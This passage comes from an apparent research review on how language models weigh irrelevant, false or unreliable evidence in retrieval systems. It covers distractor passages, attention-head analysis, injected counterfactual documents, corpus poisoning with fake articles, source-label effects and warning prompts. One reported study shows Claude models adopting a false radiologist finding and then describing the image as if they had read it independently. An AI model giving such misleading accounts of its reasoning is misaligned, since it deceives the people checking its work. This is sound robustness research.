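Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect and traced most of it to the output format. The original prompt required an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the documents didn't contain one, and all output was cut off after 15 tokens. Under these rules, Llama 3 scored 14.6% with only the right passage and 68.7% with twelve random ones added. The low score arose because 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs were placeholder text, such as a blank line to fill in. Adding random passages made such outputs less frequent.

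Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the right passage alone and 85.1% with fourteen random passages added, using a normal chat format with no five-token rule, no "NO-RES" and room for 100 tokens. The other four models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Random passages do these models little harm but don't reliably help them, so there is no reason to add them to a solver's prompt.

Mazuryk and colleagues also reproduced the damage from distracting passages, but only under the original rules; they tested their improved settings with random passages. The restrictive prompt might therefore also explain some of the drop from 56.4% to 42.8%. However, the on-topic sentences in Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems did extra harm without any such rules.

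### What irrelevant text does inside the network

Kukreja and colleagues studied why an irrelevant sentence can make a language model less likely to give the right answer. They used unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers put different text before the unfinished sentence and measured how the logit of "Berlin" changed.

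| Text added in front | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowers the logit of "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement does. The false statement is presumably still more dangerous, because it would also raise the logit of "Munich", which the table leaves out. The table's omission of wrong answers may also explain why the sentence about France seems to help here, while a passage about Joséphine's horse would count as a harmful distraction. The sentence about France shows the model what kind of answer to give, but it could also raise the logit of "Paris".

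To find the cause, Kukreja and colleagues ran each model with and without the irrelevant text, then copied parts of one run into the other to see what changed. The models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token position and update it layer by layer. The updates come from multilayer perceptrons, which work on one position at a time and can add facts associated with a word, and attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. The prediction depends on the numbers at the last position.

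Two simple explanations don't fit the evidence. The perceptrons still added Germany's associations at the word "Germany", so the irrelevant text didn't erase the model's stored knowledge. The heads that retrieve answers from the context also didn't treat the irrelevant text as an answer. They gave it about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer.

When Kukreja and colleagues replaced the output of the middle-layer attention heads at the last position with their output from the clean run, they restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models. But the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of useful evidence in those models. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where short irrelevant text raised the logit for the right answer by 0.5 on average.

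They then looked for individual heads to blame, giving each head *h* a score:

*s*(*h*) = average of *a* × max(0, *d*₁ − *d*₂)

Here *a* is the share of the head's attention from the last position that goes to the irrelevant text, *d*₁ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit without that text, and *d*₂ is its direct contribution with the text. A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and contributes less to the right answer's logit when the text is there. Kukreja and colleagues call the top scorers "intrusion heads".

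Each head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so the researchers could separate the contribution of the irrelevant sentence about computers from that of the other text. The irrelevant sentence's contribution promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin", the right answer. "Berlin" lost support because the sentence made the heads pass on less support from the question itself.

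Blocking about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context at the last position recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant material, averaged across four benchmarks including HotpotQA. The test did not block heads that the model needs for useful evidence. The 57% may be slightly high, because an appendix that compares the methods under matching conditions gives 45% for one benchmark where the main text gives 63%. Using the lower figure would reduce the average to about 52%. Replacing all the numbers at the last position with those from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 97.6%, but needing that clean run makes the method useful only for diagnosing the problem.

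Several things limit how far these results apply to a solver. The models are small and haven't been trained to act as assistants. By default, the experiments on short irrelevant text used the most harmful sentence for each question, so a typical sentence would do less harm. Someone also has to specify which tokens to block. When a prompt contained both useful and irrelevant text, as a solver's usually does, blocking both made the right answer less likely in three of the five models.

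Irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit, but the drop levelled off at about 50 tokens, and 300-token passages lowered it no further. This bears directly on the ReWOO warning about long evidence, because a couple of irrelevant sentences may be enough to cause the full drop.

### Plausible falsehood

Results were far worse on RGB's counterfactual test than on its noise test. ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly without documents, but only 9% with documents that Chen and colleagues had edited to contain a wrong answer, even though the prompt warned of factual errors.

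The comparison with 76% under heavy noise isn't quite fair, because the noise test requires the model to find the right answer in the prompt, while the counterfactual test requires it to reject its documents and use an answer found only in its stored knowledge. As Chen and colleagues point out, people supply documents on the assumption that the model lacks the knowledge. A model that relies on those documents is doing what retrieval-augmented generation normally requires.

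Pu (2026), in *BeliefRAG*, found the same difference with a much newer model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. After each search, BeliefRAG's verifier scores how well the passages support an answer, whether they conflict and what is missing. The system can then drop passages, rewrite the query and search again. On RGB, with 80% irrelevant passages, BeliefRAG scored 87%, three points below its score on clean evidence, while simpler systems scored 80% to 82%. With false passages, BeliefRAG gave the true answer to only 30% of the questions. It gave the false answer to 25%, compared with 35% to 41% for the simpler systems. The remaining 45% or so of its responses must have been other wrong answers or refusals.

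The system handled irrelevant text better than plausible falsehoods, even though it had a separate step for checking evidence. Pu used gpt-oss-120b both to write and to judge the answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the gap between 87% and 30% is too wide for that to matter much.

The system's conflict check triggered on 72% of the cases with false evidence and on 8% of ordinary questions. However, detecting a conflict doesn't supply the right answer, and some false evidence produces no conflict. The verifier's prompt forbids outside knowledge, so the verifier has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer when all the passages agree on it, as they did in the comic book run.

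BeliefRAG also shows that a system can easily be prepared for one kind of bad evidence and not another. It uses a fitted formula to estimate whether the current evidence is good enough to answer from. Pu fitted the formula on 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions, where passages almost never conflicted, and conflict got a weight of exactly zero. The formula was also less reliable on web snippets than on Wikipedia. Its ability to rank good evidence above bad fell from 0.775 to 0.651, where 0.5 is chance.

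Pu therefore argues against combining these failures into one "robustness" score. BeliefRAG's scores of 87% on irrelevant evidence and 30% on false evidence average 58.5%. A hypothetical system with scores of 60% and 57% would have the same average. That system would be a better choice than BeliefRAG for a solver whose workers sometimes guess, but a worse one if the solver's search tool returns long, padded articles.

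A warning about irrelevance has the same limitation. As in the comic book run, a solver that followed the ReWOO warning perfectly could skip the padding and still keep the false answer. The warning might even make matters worse, because the solver would have fewer statements to consider alongside the false one.

The findings on intrusion heads suggest that this isn't only a matter of wording. Kukreja and colleagues designed their fix to block irrelevant text without affecting the heads that read useful evidence. A false statement has the same form as a useful one, so those heads would probably read it just as well, but the tests covered only irrelevant and useful text.

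Widening the warning to cover doubtful answers can also lower accuracy. Mazuryk and colleagues tried one prompt that told the model to reply "Unsure about answer" if it wasn't sure. When given only the correct passage, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.1% with this prompt and 87.1% with one that simply demanded an answer from the documents. The two prompts differ in other ways, but Mazuryk and colleagues think the permission to be unsure probably caused the lower score.

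## How much weight supplied evidence deserves and gets

Whether a solver should accept supplied evidence over its own answer depends on how often it is right without help and how often the evidence is right. It should not replace a reliable answer with a worker's guess, but it should usually accept the results of a good search when its own answer is a guess. Simple arithmetic would settle the choice if both rates were available, but in practice a solver rarely has either.

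### The rule for a disagreement

Suppose the solver alone answers a multiple-choice question correctly with probability *p*, and the evidence supports the correct option with probability *r*. Their errors are independent and equally likely to fall on any wrong option. The solver picks option A, but the evidence supports option B.

B can only be correct if the evidence is right and the solver is wrong, which has probability *r*(1 − *p*). A can only be correct if the solver is right and the evidence is wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*). Whichever of them is wrong must also have landed on that particular wrong option, but the chance of this is the same in both cases and cancels out. The odds of B against A are therefore:

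*r*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *r*)

The solver should switch if *r*(1 − *p*) > *p*(1 − *r*), which simplifies to *r* > *p*. So it should follow the evidence only if the evidence is more reliable than the solver.

A solver with *p* = 0.8 should keep its answer if *r* = 0.7, because the odds in favor of switching are 0.14 to 0.24. If *r* = 0.9, the odds are 0.18 to 0.08, so it should switch.

Disagreement with the evidence should lower the solver's confidence even when the solver keeps its answer. With four options, *r* = 0.7, and a starting confidence of 80%, the solver's answer now has a 57% chance of being right, the evidence's answer has 33%, and the other two options share the remaining 10%.

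Both numbers should also describe the question at hand, because averages can mislead. A solver that is always right on three quarters of its questions and right only 20% of the time on the rest has an average accuracy of 80%. If it can tell the two groups apart, following evidence with *r* = 0.7 only on the hard quarter raises its accuracy to 92.5%, whereas comparing the averages would lead it to ignore the evidence.

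### When errors are shared

The threshold *r* > *p* still holds if the errors aren't independent. Let *c* be the probability that the solver and the evidence are both right. The probability that only the evidence is right is *r* − *c*, and the probability that only the solver is right is *p* − *c*. The first is larger exactly when *r* > *p*, whatever the value of *c*.

How much a worker's agreement with the solver should count depends on whether their errors are independent. If an independent worker with *r* = 0.7 agrees with the solver on a four-option question, the chance that their shared answer is right rises from 80% to 97%. If the worker is a second copy of the solver and makes exactly the same mistakes, the chance stays at 80%. This could easily happen in a planner-solver system, where the worker and the solver may be the same model.

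How much weight several agreeing pieces of evidence deserve depends on whether they are independent. On a four-option question, a source supports the correct answer with probability *r* and any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − *r*)/3. One piece of evidence therefore multiplies the odds of its answer against any other option by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). For a worker with *r* = 0.7, this factor is 7. The solver's own answer, which is correct with probability *p* = 0.8, has a factor of 12. One such worker shouldn't change the solver's answer, but two independent workers who agree should, since their combined factor is 7 × 7 = 49. If the second worker copied the first, the factor is still 7, and the solver should keep its answer. The three agreeing results in the comic book run also count as one, since they all rested on a single guess.

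A warning that some of the information "contains noise" doesn't help with this, because it gives no value for *r*. It would be true of workers that are right 95% of the time and of workers that are right 30% of the time, but a solver with *p* = 0.8 should follow the first group and ignore the second.

### How often models gave up correct answers in 2024

The leading models of 2024 gave evidence more weight than it deserved. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. They paired each question with a passage containing the answer, then altered that answer by different amounts. When the model's unaided answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the passage's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Giving up a correct answer this way is called a *commission error*. When only the passage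 was right, both models answered correctly about 90% of the time.

The models did respond to signs of unreliability, adopting a passage's answer less often the further it was from the truth. Without a passage, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, though the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted a passage that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" as the name of a tennis player called Sandy Gumulya, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

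The models also followed passages less when they were surer of their own answers, as they should under the rule, but the effect was weak. Even in the steepest case, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the model's unaided answer lowered its preference for the passage by 4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues then tried a method close to the rule. They ranked the probability of the model's unaided answer against those of its other unaided answers, and the probability of its answer after reading against those of its other answers after reading, then kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also kept its own wrong answer despite a correct passage more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

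Adding four more documents had a similarly mixed effect. GPT-4o's commission errors fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, but Claude Opus's accuracy when only the original passage was right also fell, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

Despite these figures, GPT-4o can still do better with documents than without them. It answered 46.7% of the questions correctly on its own and 94.1% with a correct passage. Given these rates and how often it resisted false passages, it would benefit from the passages if more than roughly 40% of them were correct. Most search systems should manage that on ordinary questions.

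In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the ideal *situated faithfulness*, the ability to answer correctly whether or not the supplied context is correct. They asked each question twice, once with a correct document and once with a false one, and averaged the two accuracies. The table shows GPT-4o's results when its prompt only told it to use the document.

| Question set | No document | Correct document | False document | Average with a document |
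|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 90.7 | 96.0 | 23.3 | 59.7 |
| RedditQA | 84.1 | 94.9 | 12.5 | 53.7 |
| PopQA | 81.0 | 97.3 | 12.3 | 54.8 |
| NaturalQA | 66.7 | 88.7 | 12.7 | 50.7 |
| FreshQA | 63.3 | 93.7 | 5.7 | 49.7 |
| ClashEval | 39.0 | 84.7 | 24.7 | 54.7 |

Half of the documents were false, so *r* was 0.5. Under the rule, a model that mostly follows its documents should lose accuracy on any set where it scores above 50% without them, and gain accuracy where it scores below 50%. GPT-4o lost accuracy on the first five sets and gained on the last. The same pattern holds on every set for the paper's other two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B.

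The false documents in RedditQA are real Reddit posts with factual mistakes, while a language model wrote most of the other false documents. GPT-4o was no better at resisting the human errors than the model-written ones.

Huang and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing between the model's own answer and the document's. In the first, the model kept its own answer if its confidence in that answer was above a threshold, and in the second, it took the document's answer if its confidence in the document was high enough. The first worked better, averaging 74.3 against 62.1 for GPT-4o and 66.9 against 53.2 for GPT-4o mini. These models could estimate *p* better than *r*.

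That makes sense, since a model can often tell whether it knows something, but a well-written false document may contain no clue that it is false. However, relying on *p* alone can lower accuracy when the documents are correct. On the ClashEval questions, where GPT-4o knew least, the first method lowered this accuracy from 84.7% to 61.6%.

### Confidence after reading

A solver could try to judge its evidence by its confidence in the answer after reading everything. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested how evidence changes the confidence of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, and whether the changes fit Bayesian probability theory. It measured confidence both by asking the models for a number and by using the probabilities they gave to the tokens of their answers.

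In one experiment, every passage contained the right answer, but some passages were more reliable than others. A more reliable passage might credit the answer to a respected source instead of an anonymous online post, or describe a controlled experiment instead of a witness's observation. Stated confidence was higher for the more reliable passages (P = 0.015, where P is the chance of a difference at least that large if reliability had no effect). Token probabilities (P = 0.758) and accuracy (P = 0.486) showed no such difference. These P-values are only rough because they come from comparing a few averages instead of individual questions.

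For a third model, Gemini-1.5-Flash, average stated confidence fell from 0.98 with a respected source to 0.82 with a weak one, while token probability rose slightly from 0.94 to 0.96. Accuracy hardly changed.

A second experiment included evidence that was right by luck, such as an explanation based on a guess or a vague memory. On science questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence was 0.85 with no evidence, 0.94 with proper evidence and 0.84 with a lucky guess. Its accuracy was 67% with no evidence, 84% with proper evidence and 85% with a lucky guess. So the model adopted the guessed answer about as readily as a well-supported one, but didn't become any more confident. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure to handle unreliable evidence. A kinder reading is that the model's stated confidence reflected the weakness of the evidence, even though its choice of answer didn't. A solver told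 to reply "with no extra words" would leave out that confidence figure.

False evidence lowered accuracy across models and datasets without reliably changing stated confidence, so confidence became much less useful as a guide to accuracy. On school arithmetic, GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 after it read false explanations, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

False evidence also misleads newer open models. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) added plausible errors to passages from HotpotQA and another question set, then sampled 15 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The false passages often made the models consistently wrong on questions they had mostly answered correctly, while their token-level uncertainty stayed low. In one example, a false sentence about an "Oliver Trump" winning the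 2024 US election led Qwen2.5-7B to name him as president, with higher scores than it had given its earlier answer.

Confidence therefore has to be measured before the model reads the evidence to serve as an estimate of *p*. A planner-solver system would need to ask the solver the question once without any evidence and keep the answer for comparison. This requires one short extra call.

### When the prompt states the reliability

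A developer who knows how often a tool is right can put that number in the prompt. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues tested whether models would use it in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026). They added a hint to four-option exam questions, in the form "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", and sampled up to 500 answers per question with and without the hint. In other versions, the hint came from a friend or a dog. The models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters because drawing so many samples takes a lot of compute.

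Guo and colleagues measured each hint's effect as a change in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a source with reliability *r* should shift the log-odds of its answer by log(3*r*/(1 − *r*)), whatever the model believed before. The shift should be zero at *r* = 25% (chance) and negative below that.

The dog's hint shifted the log-odds by at least 2 on average in Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, the two models used in most of the tests. A shift of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which would be right for a source that is correct 71% of the time. The professor's hint did better than the dog's, but the friend's did not.

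When the prompt stated the source's accuracy, the models barely used it. Raising the figure from 5% to 95% should have increased the log-odds shift towards the suggested answer by 5.89, but the increase was 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models still moved towards the suggested answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, or even zero. A source that is always wrong rules out one of the four options, so the models should have dropped that option completely. They apparently understood a direct denial, since the hint "the answer is not (X)" shifted the log-odds by −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma, but they didn't infer a denial from a low accuracy figure.

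Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by 0.44. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the suggestion as an instruction. Guo and colleagues suggest that this may come from training that rewards models for following hints. They showed that a small synthetic model responds to a useless source when it is rewarded equally for following that source and a useful one. They don't have the training records to check whether this happened in Qwen or Gemma.

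*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-8B, received a rate from a source of stated reliability, then observations that contradicted it. An ideal reasoner would discount the unreliable source from the start. Qwen3-8B didn't, although after sixteen observations it kept only 0.30 of the unreliable rate, compared with 0.77 of the reliable one. A solver that sees one result from each tool doesn't get sixteen observations, so it has to rely on the initial discount.

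The best models do far better when the rules are explicit. Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios for *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* in which a model makes three decisions while working with imperfect partners. The prompt describes how each partner performs and gives the cost of every action and failure, so the best choice at each step can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

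The weaker models often responded to the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract if the partner succeeded and move to a performance contract if it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a still more protective one after a failure. Their choices shifted in the right direction but were too cautious both times.

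For 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also supplied the exact probabilities, so the models no longer had to work them out. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones, so each model's total fell by only one. A model that is given a value for *r* can still make the wrong decision with it.

These scenarios are decision problems with stated costs, and they show that a current frontier model can do the calculation. They don't show whether it would do something similar unprompted, when given a Wikipedia passage with no reliability figure and left to guess *r*. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) suggests that models differ widely in this. After sixteen pieces of scientific evidence, Qwen3 without its thinking mode had moved furthest towards the truth, by 4.37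 decibels, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Claude Opus 5 had moved least, by 1.39 decibels, or a factor of about 1.4. Moving less isn't necessarily worse, since a careful reader might find the evidence weak.

### Who is supposed to have said it

When no number is given for *r*, the stated source is often the best clue to it. A drug dose from a medical reference deserves more weight than the same dose from a forum post. Models respond to such labels, mostly as a person would expect. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when two sources conflict, models tend to prefer governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Among sources of the same type, they prefer the more popular one.

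A source label works just as well on a false statement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on requests that contained a factual error and asked for study materials or academic papers. The models objected less often when the request credited the error to a textbook than when it credited it to a friend. Trusting the textbook label is reasonable if it is accurate, since textbooks are usually right, but nothing in the prompt proves that a textbook contains the statement.

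Counterintuitively, expressions of certainty in a prompt can lower accuracy. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added phrases such as "I think it's" after trivia questions and had GPT-3 complete the sentence. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Phrases that named a source did relatively well, and "Online says it's" reached 66%, slightly above the 63% for a plain question. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with 79.3% accuracy after emphatic phrases and 82.2% after hedged ones.

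The experiment shows that the tone of a prompt can change what a model retrieves from its stored knowledge. It doesn't show how much weight a model gives to a confident claim, because these phrases contained no answer. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto found that hedged phrases tend to accompany answers on question-and-answer websites, while phrases of certainty tend to accompany questions, which may explain the result.

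The most relevant distinction for ReWOO is between a document retrieved by search and an answer written by another model. Two studies come close to testing this distinction. In one, *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models a set of earlier answers and credited them to friends, human experts or other language models. The models followed answers credited to human experts most, even when those answers were wrong, and revised their own answers less readily when the source was another language model.

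In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, 2026), eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms when asked directly. But when they saw the track records of an expert and an algorithm and had to bet on one, they disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when its record was clearly worse. A model's trust ratings may therefore not predict which source it relies on.

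Neither study directly compares model-written text with retrieved text. ReWOO's solver couldn't tell them apart anyway, because its prompt omits the tool calls. Listing the tool beside each result would add a few tokens to the prompt and give the solver some basis for estimating *r*.

### A false finding from a tool or a radiologist

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, August 2026) tested how four Claude models respond to a false medical finding. The models first answered 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images without image-analysis tools. They then received a finding that contradicted the correct answer, and answered again.

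In one version, the model called an image analysis tool, which returned the finding as structured data. In another, the finding appeared in the conversation as a sentence credited to a radiologist. The table counts commission errors among the questions each model had first answered correctly. The last column gives results for the tool version with an added instruction to verify automated findings against the image.

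| Model | False finding from the tool | Same finding credited to a radiologist | Tool, with an instruction to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, abandoned a correct answer once in response to the tool's finding and ten times in response to the radiologist's. The design can't show whether the word "radiologist" made the difference, because the source and the channel changed together. The tool's finding was structured data that the model had requested, while the radiologist's was unrequested prose in the user's text. The model may have treated the prose as a claim from the user and agreed with it, as models often do with users. Roy and colleagues point out that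 two more conditions would separate the explanations: an automated finding delivered as prose and a radiologist's finding delivered through a tool.

The low rates for the tool also need careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 5 called the tool on only 8 of its 15 questions, so it never received the false finding on the other seven. Excluding those seven raises its rate from 20% to 37.5%. Claude Opus 5 nearly always received the finding, but it gave the same answer on 16 of 18 questions whether the finding was true or false. It may have been unaffected by the false finding simply because it ignored the tool, which would be a drawback in a solver whose tools are usually right.

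With 13 questions, one different answer changes the rate by nearly 8 percentage points. Roy and colleagues had planned to use 251 questions but stopped at 20. Other wordings of the radiologist's sentence produced as few as 7 errors out of 13 in Claude Opus 5. The large gap between tool and prose in the two newest models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact rates could be quite different in a bigger sample.

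Without help, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 90% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 5 answered 72%. Under the rule, Haiku therefore had more reason than Opus to keep its answers, but it gave up nearly all of them.

The instruction to verify seems to have helped the three weaker models, though none of the improvements is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude Opus 5 had little room to improve in these tests. Roy and colleagues tried the instruction only with the tool, not with the radiologist's sentence, where that model most needed to improve.

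The models' explanations gave almost no sign that their answers had changed. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first described the patient's diaphragm as having a normal dome shape. After receiving the radiologist's supposed finding, it described the same image as showing "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" and agreed with the radiologist. Someone who read only the second answer would take it for an independent reading of the image.

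### Supplied context or stored knowledge

Some developers want a single policy, usually that the model should follow its context. The best argument for this is that many questions are about things the model can't know. On ClashEval's news questions, GPT-4o scored 8.8% without a passage and 97.1% with a correct one. A company's internal records are an even clearer case, because public training text doesn't include them. For such questions *p* is close to zero, so almost any evidence is better than the model's own answer.

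Stored knowledge can also be wrong without seeming so. A model may name a former officeholder with high confidence because that person held the office when training ended. If it relies on that confidence, it will reject the documents that a developer added to keep it up to date. Correcting a mistake in a document is also much easier than changing a model's weights.

For some tasks, the document is right by definition. If the question is what a contract states about late payment, the answer is the contract's clause, even if it is unusual, and a solver that replaced it with the standard term would make a serious error.

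A fixed preference for context makes a system only as reliable as its evidence. GPT-4o's average on TriviaQA fell from 90.7% to 59.7% when half of its documents were false, though it could already answer most of the questions without them. Always following context also lets anyone who can get text into the prompt control the answer, and on the open web that could be almost anyone. In a planner-solver system, the context includes guesses from worker models, which may have no more knowledge than the solver.

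The disagreement is partly about which mistakes are worse. People who build systems on private records mostly worry that a model will override the records with imperfectly recalled training data, while those who build on open web search have more reason to worry that it will repeat whatever it finds. Either group can be right about its own system, because the values of *p* and *r* differ between systems.

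A sensible default is to follow the context for recent events, private facts and questions about the document itself, and to require stronger evidence when the context contradicts a stable, well-known fact. The ReWOO prompt's instruction to answer "according to provided Evidence" does not distinguish between these cases.

A solver that always chooses the source more likely to be right can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose it has a 5% chance of knowing a private fact and its only evidence is right 30% of the time. It should prefer the evidence to its own answer, but if the two disagree, the evidence has only about a 29% chance of being right. The solver should instead say that the answer is uncertain and report the evidence and its source.

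## What a written warning changes

A warning can only change how the solver uses the plan, the evidence and its stored knowledge, because it adds no information about the question. The argument for including one has three premises: the solver can distinguish good material from bad, the warning causes it to do so, and the accuracy gained on bad material outweighs the accuracy lost on good material.

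The trade between gain and loss depends on how often the evidence is bad. Suppose that a share *f* of questions comes with false evidence, and that a warning raises accuracy by *G* points on those questions and lowers it by *L* points on the rest. It helps overall if *fG* > (1 − *f*)*L*, which simplifies to:

*f* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

A warning that adds 10 points of accuracy on questions with false evidence and loses 2 on questions with correct evidence raises overall accuracy only if more than one question in six comes with false evidence. Several experiments on warnings measured the gain (*G*) but not the loss (*L*), so we can't tell from them whether the warning helped overall.

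### Telling good material from bad

Arithmetic should be an easy case, because a model can redo the calculation. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) showed five models a calculator's output for 300 calculations such as 9 × (20 + 7). To imitate a broken calculator, they changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign of the answer. In one test, the models only had to accept or reject each output. Half the outputs were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Without a warning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 each scored 92%, Command-R+ 83%, GPT-3.5 79% and Command-R 62%.

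A model can sometimes spot a wrong answer without knowing the right one. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Command-R+ rejected most of the wrong outputs, even for arithmetic problems they had failed to solve. People can similarly tell that 120 × 131 isn't 15,721 without working it out, because the answer must end in zero. But the models reacted more to how many characters differed from the correct answer than to the size of the error, and they rejected far fewer wrong outputs when the correct answer was above a million.

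Facts offer fewer clues of this kind. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the results of three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They tried several extra instructions on six models. One instruction, "Compare", was to check the central claim against the model's own knowledge and the constraints of the task before answering.

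With "Compare", the models adopted 60.0% of the planted answers to questions about facts that never change, down from 72.6%. For facts that change quickly, the figure fell only from 80.3% to 76.0%. In the summaries, adoption of a false claim fell from 33.0% to 11.4% for nineteenth-century novels, but only from 58.2% to 54.1% for papers published after the models' training ended. For older papers, it also fell by only four points, from 25.8%. The instruction directs the model to its stored knowledge, so it tends to help least with recent facts, which are a main reason for giving a model a search tool.

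### From suspicion to a better answer

Sun and colleagues also had the models answer the sums. Some prompts included a disclaimer that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and a request to verify its output. The table gives accuracy in percent. The researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning in every column except the last.

| Model | No calculator | Broken calculator, no disclaimer | Broken calculator, disclaimer | Correct calculator, no disclaimer |
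|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.7 | 46 | 81 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0 | 86 | 89 | 97.7 |
| Command-R | 52.3 | 29 | 42 | 86.3 |
| Command-R+ | 75.7 | 60 | 84 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3 | 93 | 95 | 98.3 |

With the disclaimer, GPT-3.5 scored about as well as it did with no calculator, apparently because it went back to doing the sum instead of copying the output, which is what a warning should achieve. GPT-4 had little to gain because it already ignored most of the errors. Command-R+ did better with a broken calculator and a disclaimer than with no calculator, probably because an output with one wrong digit still contains most of the right answer. False facts rarely help in this way, since the name "Dave Stevens", for example, contains no part of "James O'Barr".

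The disclaimer worked less well without the request for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5's score rose from 23% to 53%, while Command-R's fell from 16% to 14%. Worked examples made the disclaimer almost unnecessary for GPT-3.5, which scored 87% without it and 89% with it. The ReWOO solver gets no worked examples and must reply with no extra words, so an older model in that role would have had little chance to act on the warning in its prompt.

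A warning about irrelevant material is easier to act on than a warning about false material. In Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, an instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped, but the model only had to leave out a sentence, and everything it needed was still in the problem. A model that rejects false evidence has to find the right answer somewhere else. In Chen and colleagues' test with false documents, ChatGPT lost most of its accuracy despite a warning about factual errors, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warning.

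In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues (2023) added one fake document for each of 1,500 questions to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) wrote the fakes, then answered each question from the ten passages that a search system ranked highest. The fakes made up no more than 0.02% of the collection, but the search system often found them because they matched the questions closely.

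The model received a warning that "a minor portion of the passages may be designed to mislead you". Pan and colleagues compared this warning with voting, in which the software splits the passages into groups, gets an answer from each group and keeps the most common answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer. The model scored 37.1 without any fake passages.

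| Fake document | No defence | Warning | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new article that supports a wrong answer | 30.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| A real passage, edited to support a wrong answer | 27.3 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| The wrong answer, restated ten times | 23.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |

The paper reports relative changes, with the warning raising the score by 8% in one case, lowering it by 7% in another and leaving it unchanged in the third. The first two changes amount to 37 more correct answers out of 1,500 and 28 fewer, so chance may explain some of the difference. At best, the warning reversed about a third of the drop in score caused by the fakes. Pan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was trained on too few similar tasks. The edited passages may also have been especially hard to detect because they kept most of the wording of a genuine source. A model warned about fakes could easily have rejected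 a genuine passage instead.

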